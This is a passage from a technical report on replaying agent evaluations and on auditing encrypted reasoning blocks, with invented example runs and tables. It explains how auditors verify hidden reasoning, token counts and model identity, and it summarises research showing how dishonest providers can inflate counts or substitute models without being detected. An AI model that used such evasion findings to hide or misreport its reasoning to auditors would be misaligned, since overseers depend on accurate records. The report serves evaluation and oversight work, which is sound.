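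First requests and requests without encrypted content always worked, so the failures seemed intermittent. They became more frequent as customers added accounts. If LiteLLM chose randomly between two accounts, an agent would have a 1 in 32 chance of completing five follow-up requests. LiteLLM had several ways of choosing an account, so the real rate would have varied.

LiteLLM already had ways to keep related requests together, but none suited this case. One relied on `previous_response_id`, which Codex and some other clients did not send. Another sent all of a user's requests to the same account, which gave up most of the extra capacity.

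LiteLLM's developers fixed this by labelling each encrypted item with the account that produced it. When an agent sends the item back, LiteLLM checks the label, chooses the matching account and removes the label before forwarding the request. It uses that account even if the account has reached the rate limits set in LiteLLM, because the request would fail with any other. The developers initially missed streamed responses, in which the output arrives in pieces, so Codex users kept getting the error until a second fix on 3 March.

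As a side effect, a log recorded between the agent and LiteLLM now contains encrypted content with an extra label. An evaluator who wanted to replay the log by sending it straight to OpenAI would presumably have to remove the label first.

In this incident, the customer got an error. But according to its current documentation, OpenAI's API drops reasoning from another organisation and continues, so a similar routing mistake could now lower an agent's score without stopping the run.

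### How far the experiments and incidents agree

Experiments and incidents agree most closely that agents repeat work when they lose their earlier reasoning. Claude Code users complained of repetition and forgetfulness, and Li and colleagues found models repeating identical calls or rebuilding a plan they had already made. OpenAI saw GPT-5.6 Sol spend a long time reinterpreting the game before every move. In each case the agent kept producing plausible actions, so an evaluator could mistake missing reasoning for poor ability.

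This evidence is much less useful for estimating the size of the loss. The LiteLLM failures stopped requests, so they don't show how well a model works without its reasoning. Anthropic had no comparison group of users with the same settings but intact thinking. The controlled experiments do isolate the effect, but their results range from a loss of 51 points to a gain of 19 depending on the model and task, so an average would be meaningless.

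Many of the figures also come from older models. GPT-5, M2 and the Qwen3 models date from 2025, and newer versions have replaced Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-6 Astra result is more recent, but its comparison combines reasoning with compaction, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2. None of the controlled comparisons covers Claude or Gemini.

An evaluator who needs a figure for a current model will probably have to measure it. Li and colleagues suggest running 200 tasks with earlier reasoning and the same 200 without it, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten points. This would detect a collapse like Baichuan's but not a loss of 3%. For OpenAI models that support both modes, the evaluator could compare `all_turns` with `current_turn` on tasks with several user messages, because the two modes are equivalent within a single turn.

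## What each way of re-running an agent evaluation reproduces

An evaluator has to run part of an agent's run again to measure the effect of lost reasoning or to find out why the run failed. "Replay" can mean any of several ways to do this, which differ in what they keep the same, what they run again, and whether they give the model its original reasoning back.

This invented run, in which a model fixes a bug in an online shop's code, will serve as the example:

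| Step | Reasoning block | Model's action | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Run the tests | The discount test fails: expected 90, got 100 |
| 2 | B | Search for files that use `apply_discount` | `checkout.py` |
| 3 | C | Change `apply_discount` | File saved |
| 4 | D | Report that the bug is fixed | None |

The evaluator wonders whether the model would have been more careful if the search had also found a second file, `refunds.py`. They plan to edit the second tool result and see whether the model opens `refunds.py` before it reports success.

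| Operation | What stays fixed | What happens again | Does the original reasoning reach the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing the log | The whole run | Nothing | No model runs |
| Re-running the tools | The model's recorded actions | The tool calls | No model runs |
| Continuing an interrupted run | The history and files saved before the interruption | Everything after the last save | Yes, if the harness saved the blocks and the provider accepts them |
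| Forking with the history unchanged | The history before the chosen step | Everything from that step on | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Forking after an edit | The history, apart from the edit | Everything from the chosen step on | Blocks from before the edit do; later ones depend on the provider's rules |
| Starting afresh | The task, prompts and settings | Everything | No, the model reasons anew |

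### Re-running the tools

Neither viewing a log nor re-running its tools involves a call to the model API, so the provider's rules about reasoning blocks don't matter. To re-run the tools, the harness repeats the recorded actions in a fresh environment, here running the tests, searching the code and changing the function. This can show whether the environment still behaves as it did, but the results may not match exactly.

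Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-ran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the original settings, as far as they could reconstruct them, 42 runs matched the record in printed output, database changes and test results. Most of the other 29 mismatches were minor, and 25 of those runs first differed in the text giving a login token's expiry time. When Liu and Lu also reset the random-number generator before every action, 68 runs matched.

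As a side effect, resetting the generator made all 20 logins in one run return the same token, whereas without the resets each token was different. Both versions had printed the recorded output and passed all the checks. Liu and Lu then had each version log out of its current session and use the first token again. The token still worked in the version with 20 different tokens but not in the other. An agent continuing from these two apparently identical states could take the same action and get different results.

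### Continuing an interrupted run

Inspect can save checkpoints during a long evaluation. According to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, a checkpoint contains the agent's messages, the event history and chosen files from the sandbox, the isolated environment where the agent's tools run. After a crash, Inspect restores these in a new sandbox, and the agent continues from there. Checkpoints don't include running programs or anything the agent changed outside the sandbox. If the agent had started a test server before the checkpoint, the restored messages would still include that step, but the server would no longer be running.

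The saved messages presumably include the reasoning blocks. If the example run crashed during step 3, the model could resume from a checkpoint saved just after step 2, with blocks A and B, and would produce a new block C. But by default Inspect saves a checkpoint only every 500,000 tokens, so a run this short would start again from the beginning.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, runs Inspect evaluations on its own platform. METR's *Checkpointing & resume* explains that checkpoints leave out sandbox files unless the task or the evaluator lists which ones to save. A model resuming after step 3 could therefore see in its history that it had changed `apply_discount`, while the file still contained the bug.

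METR lists the model configuration as safe to change before resuming from a checkpoint. This appears to mean only that the software can still load the checkpoint, not that a different model could use the earlier reasoning.

### Forking with the history unchanged

To fork the example run at step 4, the harness restores the files as they were after step 3, sends the recorded history with blocks A, B and C, and lets the model produce step 4 again. The prefix is unchanged, so the blocks pass the prefix check. Repeating this 50 times would show whether the model usually stops at this point or did so by chance.

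An unchanged fork also gives the evaluator a baseline for judging corrections, and that baseline can be high. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) took 62 failed runs of simulated office work, chosen partly because the agents had failed the same tasks repeatedly. They restored each run to a random step, repeated the agent's own action and let the agent continue, and it succeeded 27.7% of the time. An evaluator who corrected one action in each run and saw 28% succeed might credit the correction, even though restarting alone would have done about as well.

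Restoring an environment from a saved state may not reproduce its behavior. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They continued from each state with a fixed rule for choosing actions, so no model was involved. When tools failed 5% of the time, the restored environment behaved differently from the original in 9 of the 24 cases. When tools failed 20% of the time, it behaved differently in 20 of the 24.

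The saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every restored version matched the original. Their usual checks would have missed the fault, because five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another and the final grade never changed. They recommend comparing an unedited restored run with the original and reporting how often the two agree.

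### Forking after an edit

The evaluator now changes the second tool result to list both `checkout.py` and `refunds.py`. The effect on the reasoning depends on where they restart the run.

Restarting at step 3 is the cleanest way to test an edit to the search result, because no reasoning is lost. The model produced reasoning blocks A and B before it saw the result, so their prefixes are unchanged. It then reads the edited result and writes a new block C, so at step 4 it has A, B and the new C.

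But it may not answer the evaluator's question. With a new step 3, the model might open `refunds.py` immediately or fix the bug in a different way. To find out whether the model would check `refunds.py` after making the same code change, the evaluator has to keep the recorded step 3 and restart at step 4. Block C then follows a tool result that has changed.

| Case | What the third call receives, restarting at step 3 | What the fourth call receives, restarting at step 4 |
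|---|---|---|
| Reasoning intact | The edited result, with blocks A and B | The edited result and the recorded code change, with blocks A, B and C |
| Blocks dropped | The same, since no block follows the edit | The same messages, with only blocks A and B |
| Error | The same, since there is nothing to reject | Nothing, because the API rejects the request |

As in the taxi example, the model and the account determine which row applies. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, for instance, would lose block C.

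Suppose the provider drops block C, and the model now opens `refunds.py` before reporting success. It may have opened the file because the search result mentioned it. But block C may have contained the model's reasons for thinking its change was safe, and without them the model may have gone back to check its work. Agents that lose their reasoning often repeat earlier work, so this one might have opened more files even without the edit.

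Keeping block C causes a different problem, because it probably contains the outdated conclusion that only `checkout.py` uses the function. Neither version of the step 4 fork recreates what would have happened if the search had really found two files, because the model would then have written a different block C.

The edit also changes only what the model sees. Unless the evaluator changes the code as well, `refunds.py` won't contain the function. That doesn't matter if the evaluator only wants to know whether the model opens the file, but a longer continuation would expose the mismatch. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore distinguish the effect of what an agent is shown from the total effect of an event. Measuring the total effect requires restarting before the event or changing both the history and the environment.

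### A control fork

A second fork can separate the effect of the edit from the effect of losing block C. In this control fork, the model loses the same block, but the tool result keeps its original meaning. The evaluator could add a space at the end of the second tool result so that the provider drops block C, then use `input_transformations` to check that both forks lost the same blocks. On Claude models that enforce the prefix check, the evaluator would also need to set `prefix_mismatch_behavior` to `drop_block`, or both requests would fail.

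These results are invented to show the comparison:

| Fork at step 4 | Block C | Runs in which the model opens `refunds.py` |
|---|---|---|
| History unchanged | Kept | 10% |
| Control, with an added space | Dropped | 25% |
| Edited search result | Dropped | 60% |

The edited fork's rate was 50 points higher than the unchanged fork's. The control fork shows that 15 of those points came from losing block C and the other 35 from the edit.

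Canale and Soulis use a similar control to score corrections to failed runs. For each corrected action, they also replay the agent's original action from the same step and subtract its success rate. This removes the effect of restarting. The control fork accounts for lost reasoning in the same way.

The 35 points measure the effect of the edit on a model without block C. With block C, the effect could be larger or smaller, and an outside evaluator can't measure it if the provider always drops the block after an edit. The control is also less useful when the edit comes early in a long run. Both forks would then lose nearly all their reasoning, so the comparison would be weak evidence of how the edit affects an agent working normally. If the loss ruined the model's performance, both forks would fail and the edit would seem to have no effect.

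### When only some replays lose their reasoning

Sometimes only some of the replays lose their reasoning, for example because a gateway sends some requests through an account that can't use the blocks. The overall success rate is then a weighted average:

observed success = (1 − d)p₁ + d·p₀

Here d is the share of replays that lost reasoning, p₁ is the success rate with the reasoning and p₀ is the success rate without it. As an illustration, suppose p₁ is 0.60, p₀ is 0.50 and 40% of the replays lost their reasoning:

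0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.56

The ten-point loss in the affected replays looks like a four-point drop overall, which is easy to mistake for chance variation. To detect it with a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of finding a real difference of this size), the evaluator would need about this many runs in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.56 × 0.44) / 0.04² ≈ 2,400

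Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that significance level and power. Few agent evaluations are this large. If the evaluator instead compared replays that all kept their reasoning with replays that all lost it, the difference would be ten points, and about 385 runs per group would be enough.

Separating the two kinds of replay is therefore much more efficient than comparing overall averages. The evaluator could sort existing replays by whether the API reported dropping reasoning, but the groups may differ in other ways. Longer runs, for instance, have more reasoning blocks that could be dropped and may also be harder. The evaluator can avoid this problem by running both kinds of replay from the same starting points, keeping the reasoning in one and removing it in the other.

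These estimates treat every run as independent, but repeated runs of the same task tend to have similar results, so the true numbers may be higher. Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed, but have not carried out, a study with three runs from each of 288 saved states in every condition. They estimate that these 864 runs per condition could detect a difference of about 8–10 points.

### Starting afresh

In a new run, the harness sends no old reasoning blocks, so the provider has nothing to drop. This makes a new run the simplest way to measure how often a model succeeds at a task, but less useful for explaining a particular run. In a new attempt at the bug fix, the model might never search for `apply_discount`, so there would be no second tool result to edit. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which uses replays to improve how agents manage their context, describes full reruns as costly and hard to interpret,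 since later steps can differ for reasons unrelated to the change being tested.

### Why an exact repeat is unlikely

Even if the evaluator forks at step 3 with every block intact, the new step will probably differ from the recorded one. Language models choose each token partly at random, and one different token can lead to different reasoning and then a different action.

A setting called temperature controls how random these choices are, and evaluators sometimes set it to zero to make runs more repeatable. According to Anthropic, recent Claude models, including Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, reject any temperature other than the default. From API version 2026-10-21, the API returns an error if a request to any model includes the setting. A harness that always sends a temperature would need changing before it could use that version.

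Even a temperature of zero wouldn't guarantee identical output. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that a provider's servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can slightly change the rounding in the model's calculations.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp regenerated 56 calls to a model hosted by another company, using the same random seed each time. Such repeats are hard to study because once a run departs from the original, its later calls have different inputs, as happened with 52 of the 56. This left only four outputs to compare, and none matched the original. On a system they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The hosted test was very small, and the service may have ignored the seed.

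Evaluators can't always force a model to repeat its earlier response either. With some models, they can write the start of the answer for the model to complete, or require it to call a particular tool. Anthropic says that Claude 4.6 and later models reject prewritten openings. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the Fable and Mythos models from 5.1 onwards also reject forced tool calls. On models that accept forced calls, the response starts with the tool call and has no thinking block, so the evaluator would get the recorded action without any reasoning before it.

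The evaluator can still put the recorded action in the history and continue from the next step, as in the step 4 fork. This reproduces the action but doesn't test whether the model would choose it again.

Tool results can also change between runs, since a web search may return new pages or a package the agent installs may have a newer version. Reusing the original results avoids this only while the model makes the same calls. If the model searches for something new, there is no recorded result to return.

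### Another model, another account or a later date

Evaluators sometimes fork a run with a different model to see whether it would handle the same situation better. The visible history transfers, but the reasoning may not. For example, if Claude Opus 5.5 takes over the bug fix from Fable 5.1 at step 4, it can't use reasoning blocks A, B and C. Comparing it with a Fable 5.1 run that keeps those blocks would give Fable an advantage. A fairer comparison would include a fork in which Fable 5.1 also continues without them.

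An outside auditor who tries to repeat a company's results faces a similar problem. If the blocks are tied to the company's account, the auditor's "unchanged" fork would run without the earlier reasoning. The company could run the fork both with and without the blocks. The auditor could then try to reproduce the result without the blocks, but would have to trust the company about the result with them.

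Fewer kinds of replay remain possible over time. A saved log stays readable, and the tools can run again if someone has preserved the environment. Forking with the original model works only while the provider offers that model. Once the provider retires it, the encrypted blocks are useful only if another available model can read them. Canale and Soulis warn that models served through an API can change, while an evaluator can keep using the same copy of an open-weight model.

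### Resampling reasoning on open-weight models

With an open-weight model, the evaluator has the full text of blocks A, B and C and can put it back into the prompt after any edit. They can also control the hardware and the random seed. Shah found that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed repeated its output exactly.

Shah's software can change a step by generating it again, forcing a different action, replacing the tool result (such as the second one in the bug-fixing run), editing the history, or switching models from that point on. It then runs the agent from there many times and measures how often the outcome changes.

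Regenerating an early step also regenerates every later step, so a harmless first step can seem to have caused a failure that came from the third. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which regenerating it still clearly changes the outcome. This method found the right step in artificial examples with a known cause, but Shah did not validate it on real agent failures.

Other researchers resample parts of the reasoning itself, which requires access to the raw text. *Thought Anchors* (2025) estimates how much each sentence influences later sentences and the final answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) introduces an error into one step of the reasoning, deletes everything after it and has the model continue from there. In its experiments, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained to reason, tended to stop these errors from spreading. An edit may therefore have little effect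 because the model corrects the error, even if the edited step matters.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that artificial edits to reasoning had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with resampling, in which researchers have the model write several continuations and then pick one with the property they want to study. To test block C, an evaluator could therefore generate many versions and select those in which the model plans to check `refunds.py`. This would probably work better than inserting a handwritten sentence.

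Deleting a sentence may not remove its influence either. Macar and colleagues gave models hints that affected their answers without appearing in the reasoning. The hints influenced the reasoning gradually, and the effect remained after the researchers removed them. If the assumption that only one file used the function had shaped all of block C, deleting the sentence that stated it might change little.

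*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) applies a similar method to whole conversations, changing one of the model's earlier replies and then replaying the user's recorded messages. This could help in tests with simulated customers, but a recorded message might answer a question that is no longer in the conversation.

An evaluator using an open-weight model could also run the fork that strict providers prevent, with both the edited search result and the original block C in context. The result would be a poor guide to what other models, such as Claude or GPT-6.2, would do, because models differ so much in how they respond to lost reasoning.

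## What an evaluator can verify about the reasoning a model carried

With a closed model, the evaluator has only ciphertext and the provider's account of what happened to it. The statement that the model "had its earlier reasoning" when it booked a taxi, for example, combines several claims, and some are much easier to check than others.

The table separates what the client can check during the run from what an outsider can check later with only the log.

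| Claim about a reasoning block | The client, during the run | An outsider with only the log |
|---|---|---|
| The API returned it and the harness sent it back | Can check alone, from the raw response and request | Has to trust the client's log |
| Its bytes are unchanged | Can check alone, by comparing the two copies | Can compare the logged copies, but the client could have changed both |
| The provider made it | Relies on the API to accept or reject it | Cannot check |
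| It belongs to this conversation | Knows from its own records; only the provider's prefix check can confirm it | Cannot check |
| The model received it at the next step | Relies on the provider's report | Has to trust both the provider and the client |
| It has the length the provider billed for | Relies on the provider's report | Has to trust both |
| The summary describes it accurately | Cannot check | Cannot check |
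| It influenced the next action | Can estimate an average effect from forks, but cannot check a single action | Cannot check without running forks |

An outsider has to trust both the provider and the evaluator, because the provider's reports are ordinary text in the API response. A dishonest evaluator could edit the token count or the list of dropped blocks before publishing the log, and the edit would leave no trace.

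### Hashes, encryption and signatures

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes are very strong evidence that two files are identical. But hashing involves no secret, so someone who alters a file can easily compute a new hash for it.

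*Authenticated encryption* uses a secret key to hide a text and to make any later change detectable. In simplified form:

(c, t) = Encrypt(k, m, a)

Here k is the key, m is the reasoning, c is the ciphertext and t is a short tag. The tag also covers the optional data a, which is not encrypted. When a block comes back, the server recomputes the tag from k, c and a, and rejects the block if the result differs from t.

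A prefix check could work by storing a hash of the earlier conversation in each block. Editing that conversation would then make the block fail the check, even if the block's own bytes were intact. The real checks are probably more detailed. OpenAI's check allows a client to delete whole items, which would change a single hash of the whole prefix, so OpenAI may hash each item separately.

The same key makes and checks the tags, so an outsider without it can't tell a genuine tag from random bytes. An outsider given the key could check the tags, but could also read every block encrypted with that key and make new ones that would pass.

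A *public-key signature* avoids this problem by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key:

s = Sign(private key, data)

Verify(public key, data, s) = yes or no

Only the holder of a private key can make a signature, but anyone can verify it. Signing does not hide the data, so a provider that also wanted secrecy could encrypt the reasoning and then sign the ciphertext. An outsider could then confirm who made a block without being able to read it.

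### What the blocks look like from outside

Outsiders probably can't verify Anthropic's `signature` field, despite its name. In May 2026, Matthew Green, the cryptographer who writes Cryptography Engineering, examined the reasoning blocks that OpenAI and Anthropic return. The core of each is a random-looking string that appears to be authenticated ciphertext. The string gets longer when the model reasons more, and the API returns an error if any of it is altered.

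Green's description of OpenAI's format is partly a guess, because it assumes that the blocks follow Fernet, a public standard for encrypted messages. Fernet messages include an unencrypted creation time. If Green is right, anyone can read when a block was made, but only OpenAI can confirm that time.

Anthropic's blocks contain several opaque fields that authenticate one another, so a client can't change one or replace it with a field from another block. One field is 64 bytes long, the length of some common digital signatures, but after testing it, Green concluded that there appears to be no actual signature.

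Only Anthropic's server, which has the secret key, can use the field to confirm that Claude generated a block. Anthropic also tells developers not to interpret or parse the field, so the format could change without notice.

### Asking the API

A client can test where a reasoning block came from by sending it back. If the API accepts the block but rejects a copy with one character changed, the provider very probably made it. Unless the client used a gateway, it also knows that the block arrived over a secure connection to the provider's server. But a record of the connection can't prove to anyone else where the block came from, because the client holds the same session keys as the server and could have written the record itself.

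This test might also work for an outside auditor, even on blocks that work only in the evaluator's account. Anthropic's API drops a valid block from another account without an error, but it rejects a damaged one. If the auditor sent the original and an altered copy, and only the copy caused an error, the original would probably be genuine. This is an inference from the documented errors, and the test would fail if the API checked the account before checking for damage.

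Verifying that the model received the reasoning is harder, because a provider can accept a block without showing it to the model, as OpenAI does with some blocks from earlier turns. The provider's list of dropped blocks is not independent evidence, since it comes from the same servers that assemble the context.

For separate evidence that the model received its earlier reasoning, an evaluator could look for an effect that only the hidden reasoning would explain. For example, they could ask the model to choose a random eight-digit number in its reasoning without writing it in the answer, then continue the conversation from that point twenty times, asking for the number each time. If the model gives the same number all twenty times with the reasoning block included, and various numbers when the block is missing, it almost certainly received the block. This test might be especially useful for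 Gemini, where a successful request doesn't show whether the model received the block.

The result would apply only to those requests, not to an earlier run. Some Claude models might also refuse the question as an attempt to extract their reasoning. A failure would be ambiguous, since the model might never have chosen a number.

### Hashing a log

An evaluator can make later tampering detectable by hashing the log when the run ends and publishing the hash. Suppose they publish the hash on 1 December and release the log in March. A reader who computes the same hash from the released log knows that nobody has changed the log, including its encrypted blocks, since 1 December.

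But the log may have been wrong on 1 December. The evaluator could have invented block B or removed an embarrassing message before hashing. They could also have run the test ten times and hashed only the most convenient run. Publishing a numbered list of planned runs beforehand would make a missing run easier to notice.

Hashing each step as it happens gives stronger evidence:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

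The symbol ‖ means the two pieces of data are joined. Each hash depends on all the earlier ones, so the evaluator can't later insert, remove or reorder steps without changing the final hash. If they send each hash to an outside timestamping service during the run, they also can't rewrite an early step after seeing how the run ended.

A publisher who removes reasoning blocks from a log can leave the hash of each block in its place. If a dispute arises, the publisher can give an auditor the original block, and the auditor can hash it to confirm that it is the one that was removed.

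This would be unsafe for a password or a short tool call, because a reader could hash likely values until one matched. Adding a long random value r before hashing prevents such guessing:

commitment = H(r ‖ m)

The result is called a *commitment*. Its maker can publish it now and reveal r and the message m later, but can't change the message in the meantime.

### Counting hidden tokens

Most research on auditing hidden reasoning concerns its length, because length affects customers' bills. Evaluators also need an accurate token count if they use it to judge how much a model reasoned.

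The size of the ciphertext gives a rough check on the reported token count. English text averages about four characters per token, and the encoding used for these blocks adds about a third to the length. A block of 890 tokens should be about 4,700 characters long if the provider encrypts plain text without compressing or padding it. An evaluator could compare size with reported tokens across many blocks and look for outliers, but a provider could hide overstated counts by making the blocks longer.

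*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider commit to the hidden reasoning and then reveal samples of it to a trusted auditor. The commitment is a *Merkle tree*. The provider hashes every item, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains, and gives the root to the auditor. It can later reveal a single item with one neighbouring hash from each level below the root, and the auditor can confirm that the item was in the tree. With 890 tokens padded to 1,024 items, ten neighbouring hashes would be enough.

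CoIn's items are embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each token and of the passage around it. A provider could still add meaningless tokens before building the tree, so two small neural networks check whether sampled tokens fit their passage and whether the passage fits the final answer. If a passage fails, the auditor tries others and flags the provider only if none passes.

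CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated samples on average when the fake tokens outnumbered the real ones three to one, but only 40.1% when 10% of tokens were forged. Its networks also misjudged about 12% of genuine samples when comparing passages with answers and 17% when comparing tokens with passages. Some real reasoning has little obvious connection to the answer, such as an approach the model tried and abandoned.

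Building the tree takes little computing power. The larger drawback is disclosure. With passages of 256 tokens, an average audit of an honest sample exposed the embeddings of 38% of its passages. When Sun and colleagues had a language model try to reconstruct passages from the exposed material, it recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording. A provider worried about distillation might not accept even this much disclosure.

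*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents PALACE, which uses the prompt and the answer to predict how long the reasoning should have been. It needs no access to the reasoning during an audit. One version came within 33% of the true length for 88% of general questions, but for only 58–64% of mathematics, coding and medical questions. If the true length is 890 tokens, an estimate within that margin could be anywhere from about 600 to 1,180. Errors on individual questions partly cancel out when added together, and the same version's totals over many questions were off by 5–17%.

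PALACE would probably work less well on agents. A full mathematical solution gives some indication of how much reasoning went into it, but a call to book a 10 AM taxi looks the same whether the model used fifty tokens of reasoning or five thousand. The provider also has to supply genuine samples of the model's reasoning to train the predictor.

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Token Inflation* that a dishonest provider can defeat both methods. Reusing genuine passages raised the token count by an average of 1,469% without CoIn detecting it, which would turn a $100 reasoning bill into about $1,569. Tampering with PALACE's training data raised its predictions by 247% for the targeted answers. Even a statistical audit that could read the full reasoning missed a 51% overstatement, because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way.

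These attacks affect agent evaluations as well as bills. A commitment fixes the text that the provider submitted, but does not show that the model generated it. A provider could commit to a plausible explanation for the taxi booking that played no part in the model's decision to book the taxi. Choosing the scoring network only after the provider had committed cut the share of fabricated passages that passed from 73% to at most 28%, but did not solve this problem.

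*The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related audit for detecting providers that secretly make a model write longer answers. The audit sends each question twice, once normally and once with an instruction that encourages a longer answer. If the provider is already lengthening the output, the instruction adds much less than usual. On four open-weight models, the audit had an average detection rate of 85.1% and a false-positive rate below 2%. It flagged 7 of 15 commercial services. However, it assumes that customers can see all the output they pay for, so it doesn't apply to hidden reasoning.

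### Which model answered

Evaluators also need to know whether the service used the model they requested. A substitute may be worse at the task and may be unable to use the original model's reasoning blocks.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that the available tests of which model a provider is running were easy to evade. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing did no better than chance at distinguishing full models from quantised versions, which store the model's numbers less precisely to save money. Asking a model for its name fails if the provider has instructed it how to answer. Checking for identical output also fails, because even with random sampling turned off, commercial services' answers to 100 prompts never exactly matched those from a local copy.

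The best signal came from log probabilities, which show how likely each token was under the model. To use them, an auditor needs a copy of the claimed model and a provider that returns them. A dishonest provider could stop returning them or return genuine ones only when it suspects an audit.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, needs only the returned text and a local copy of the claimed model. It gives each response a score:

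z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ measures how unlikely token t is under the claimed model, Hₜ is the expected value of that measure, and σₜ² is its variance. A response from another model is likely to contain tokens that are improbable under the claimed model, which raises z. An honest provider's settings can also raise z, but they tend to affect all responses together. The test therefore adjusts the assumed temperature to centre the scores, then counts the responses that still score above 3.

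With 200 requests, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 commercial endpoints that appeared to be honest. In simulations of dishonest services where 10% of responses came from a substitute model, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 settings. It failed completely in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, served by its developer. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

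An earlier method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), checks whether an API's response ranks randomly among responses from a local copy. In *API-TAIL*'s main comparison, it detected none of the 10% substitutions after being calibrated to tolerate legitimate differences between providers.

Outside auditors have no local copy of a closed model, but they can compare a reseller's API with the official one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. They sent prompts designed to identify the model and compared the responses with those of known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed this check and another three differed substantially from the official version. On a medical test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers.

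These failures are a good reason to avoid unofficial resellers, but a pass proves little, because the method is probabilistic and a reseller can change models the next day. The method also can't test the official API, because it uses that API as the standard.

| Method | What it tests | What the auditor needs | Tried on commercial services? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Length of hidden reasoning | A commitment and samples from the provider | No, only on DeepSeek-R1's readable reasoning |
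| PALACE | Length of hidden reasoning | Training examples from the provider | No, only on readable reasoning from DeepSeek models |
| Chen and colleagues' paired questions | Secretly lengthened answers | Ordinary API access | Yes, 15 services |
| API-TAIL | Model identity | The claimed model's weights | Yes, but with simulated substitution |
| Zhang and colleagues' fingerprint test | Model identity | Access to the official API | Yes, 24 endpoints from three resellers |

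None of these methods tests whether the model received its earlier reasoning. A provider could run the right model, report the correct number of tokens and still leave out block A.

### Proving how the provider ran the model

*Zero-knowledge proofs*, the most ambitious alternative, could let a provider prove that a particular model produced an output from a particular input without revealing the model or the hidden text. The proof could cover the reasoning blocks in the input. But according to Cai and colleagues, producing such proofs for large language models still takes a great deal of extra computation.

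A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, requires less computation. It is a protected part of a processor that runs software in isolation and produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of which software it loaded. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one GPU with and without this protection. With 64 requests at once, the protected version processed about 3% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to start responding. With one request at a time, it processed about 15% fewer tokens per second. The largest commercial models run across many processors, so the slowdown may differ for them.

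With hardware attestation, the customer would have to trust the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider. Someone would also have to inspect the attested software, because its hash doesn't show what it does. For agent evaluations, the attestation would need to cover the program that decrypts reasoning blocks and assembles the prompt. If it covered only the model, other software could remove a reasoning block before the prompt reached the enclave.

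### Signed receipts

Four designs could let outsiders check more about carried reasoning. Only some of them come from published proposals.

| Design | Status | What it would add | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested inference | Published proposal | Evidence of which software and model ran | Hardware, inspection and provider adoption |
| Signed receipt listing the blocks shown | Inference, extending a published proposal for token counts | A provider's statement that the evaluator can't alter | The statement could be false |
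| Commitment opened later to an auditor | Published for token counts; its use for agent incidents is an inference | Reasoning that the provider can't rewrite afterwards | Disclosure of reasoning |
| Decryption keys held in escrow | Inference | Access without asking the provider each time | A stolen key could expose many runs |

Hoque and colleagues propose counting tokens inside an enclave, which would return a signed receipt linking the count to the request. They did not build this system. They also point out that a provider could send fabricated reasoning through the counter and get a valid receipt for it.

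A receipt for carried reasoning could include more. For the taxi booking, it might look like this:

```
request:         hash of everything the client sent
model:           the model that answered
blocks shown:    hash of block A
blocks dropped:  none
reasoning:       890 tokens
response:        hash of everything returned, including block B
time:            2026-12-01 14:02:11 UTC
signature:       made with the provider's private key
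```

Any reader with the provider's public key could confirm that the provider issued this receipt and that the evaluator had not edited it. The reader would then have to trust only the provider about whether the model received block A. A false receipt could also harm the provider, because it would remain as evidence if internal records later contradicted it.

Signing a short receipt requires very little computation, and the objection about distillation is weak because the receipt contains no reasoning to train on. Its contents are close to what OpenAI and Anthropic already report unsigned. A provider might be more concerned about the legal consequences of signing billions of statements, some of which would be wrong because of ordinary software faults. To protect privacy, the hashes would need random values added, because otherwise someone could guess the text of a short request and check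 whether its hash matched.

### Opening the reasoning later

Suppose the taxi comes at the wrong hour and the evaluator wants an auditor to read block B. The evaluator has the ciphertext and could give it to the provider to decrypt for the auditor. This might work even if the provider kept no copy of the block, as long as it still has the key.

The auditor would then have to trust the provider's decryption. With some common forms of authenticated encryption, including the two that Green thought Anthropic might use, someone who controls the keys can prepare a ciphertext that decrypts to different contents under two keys. A provider would have to plan this before returning the block, so the risk is remote in an ordinary incident. The provider could remove the risk by issuing a signed commitment to the readable reasoning with the original response.

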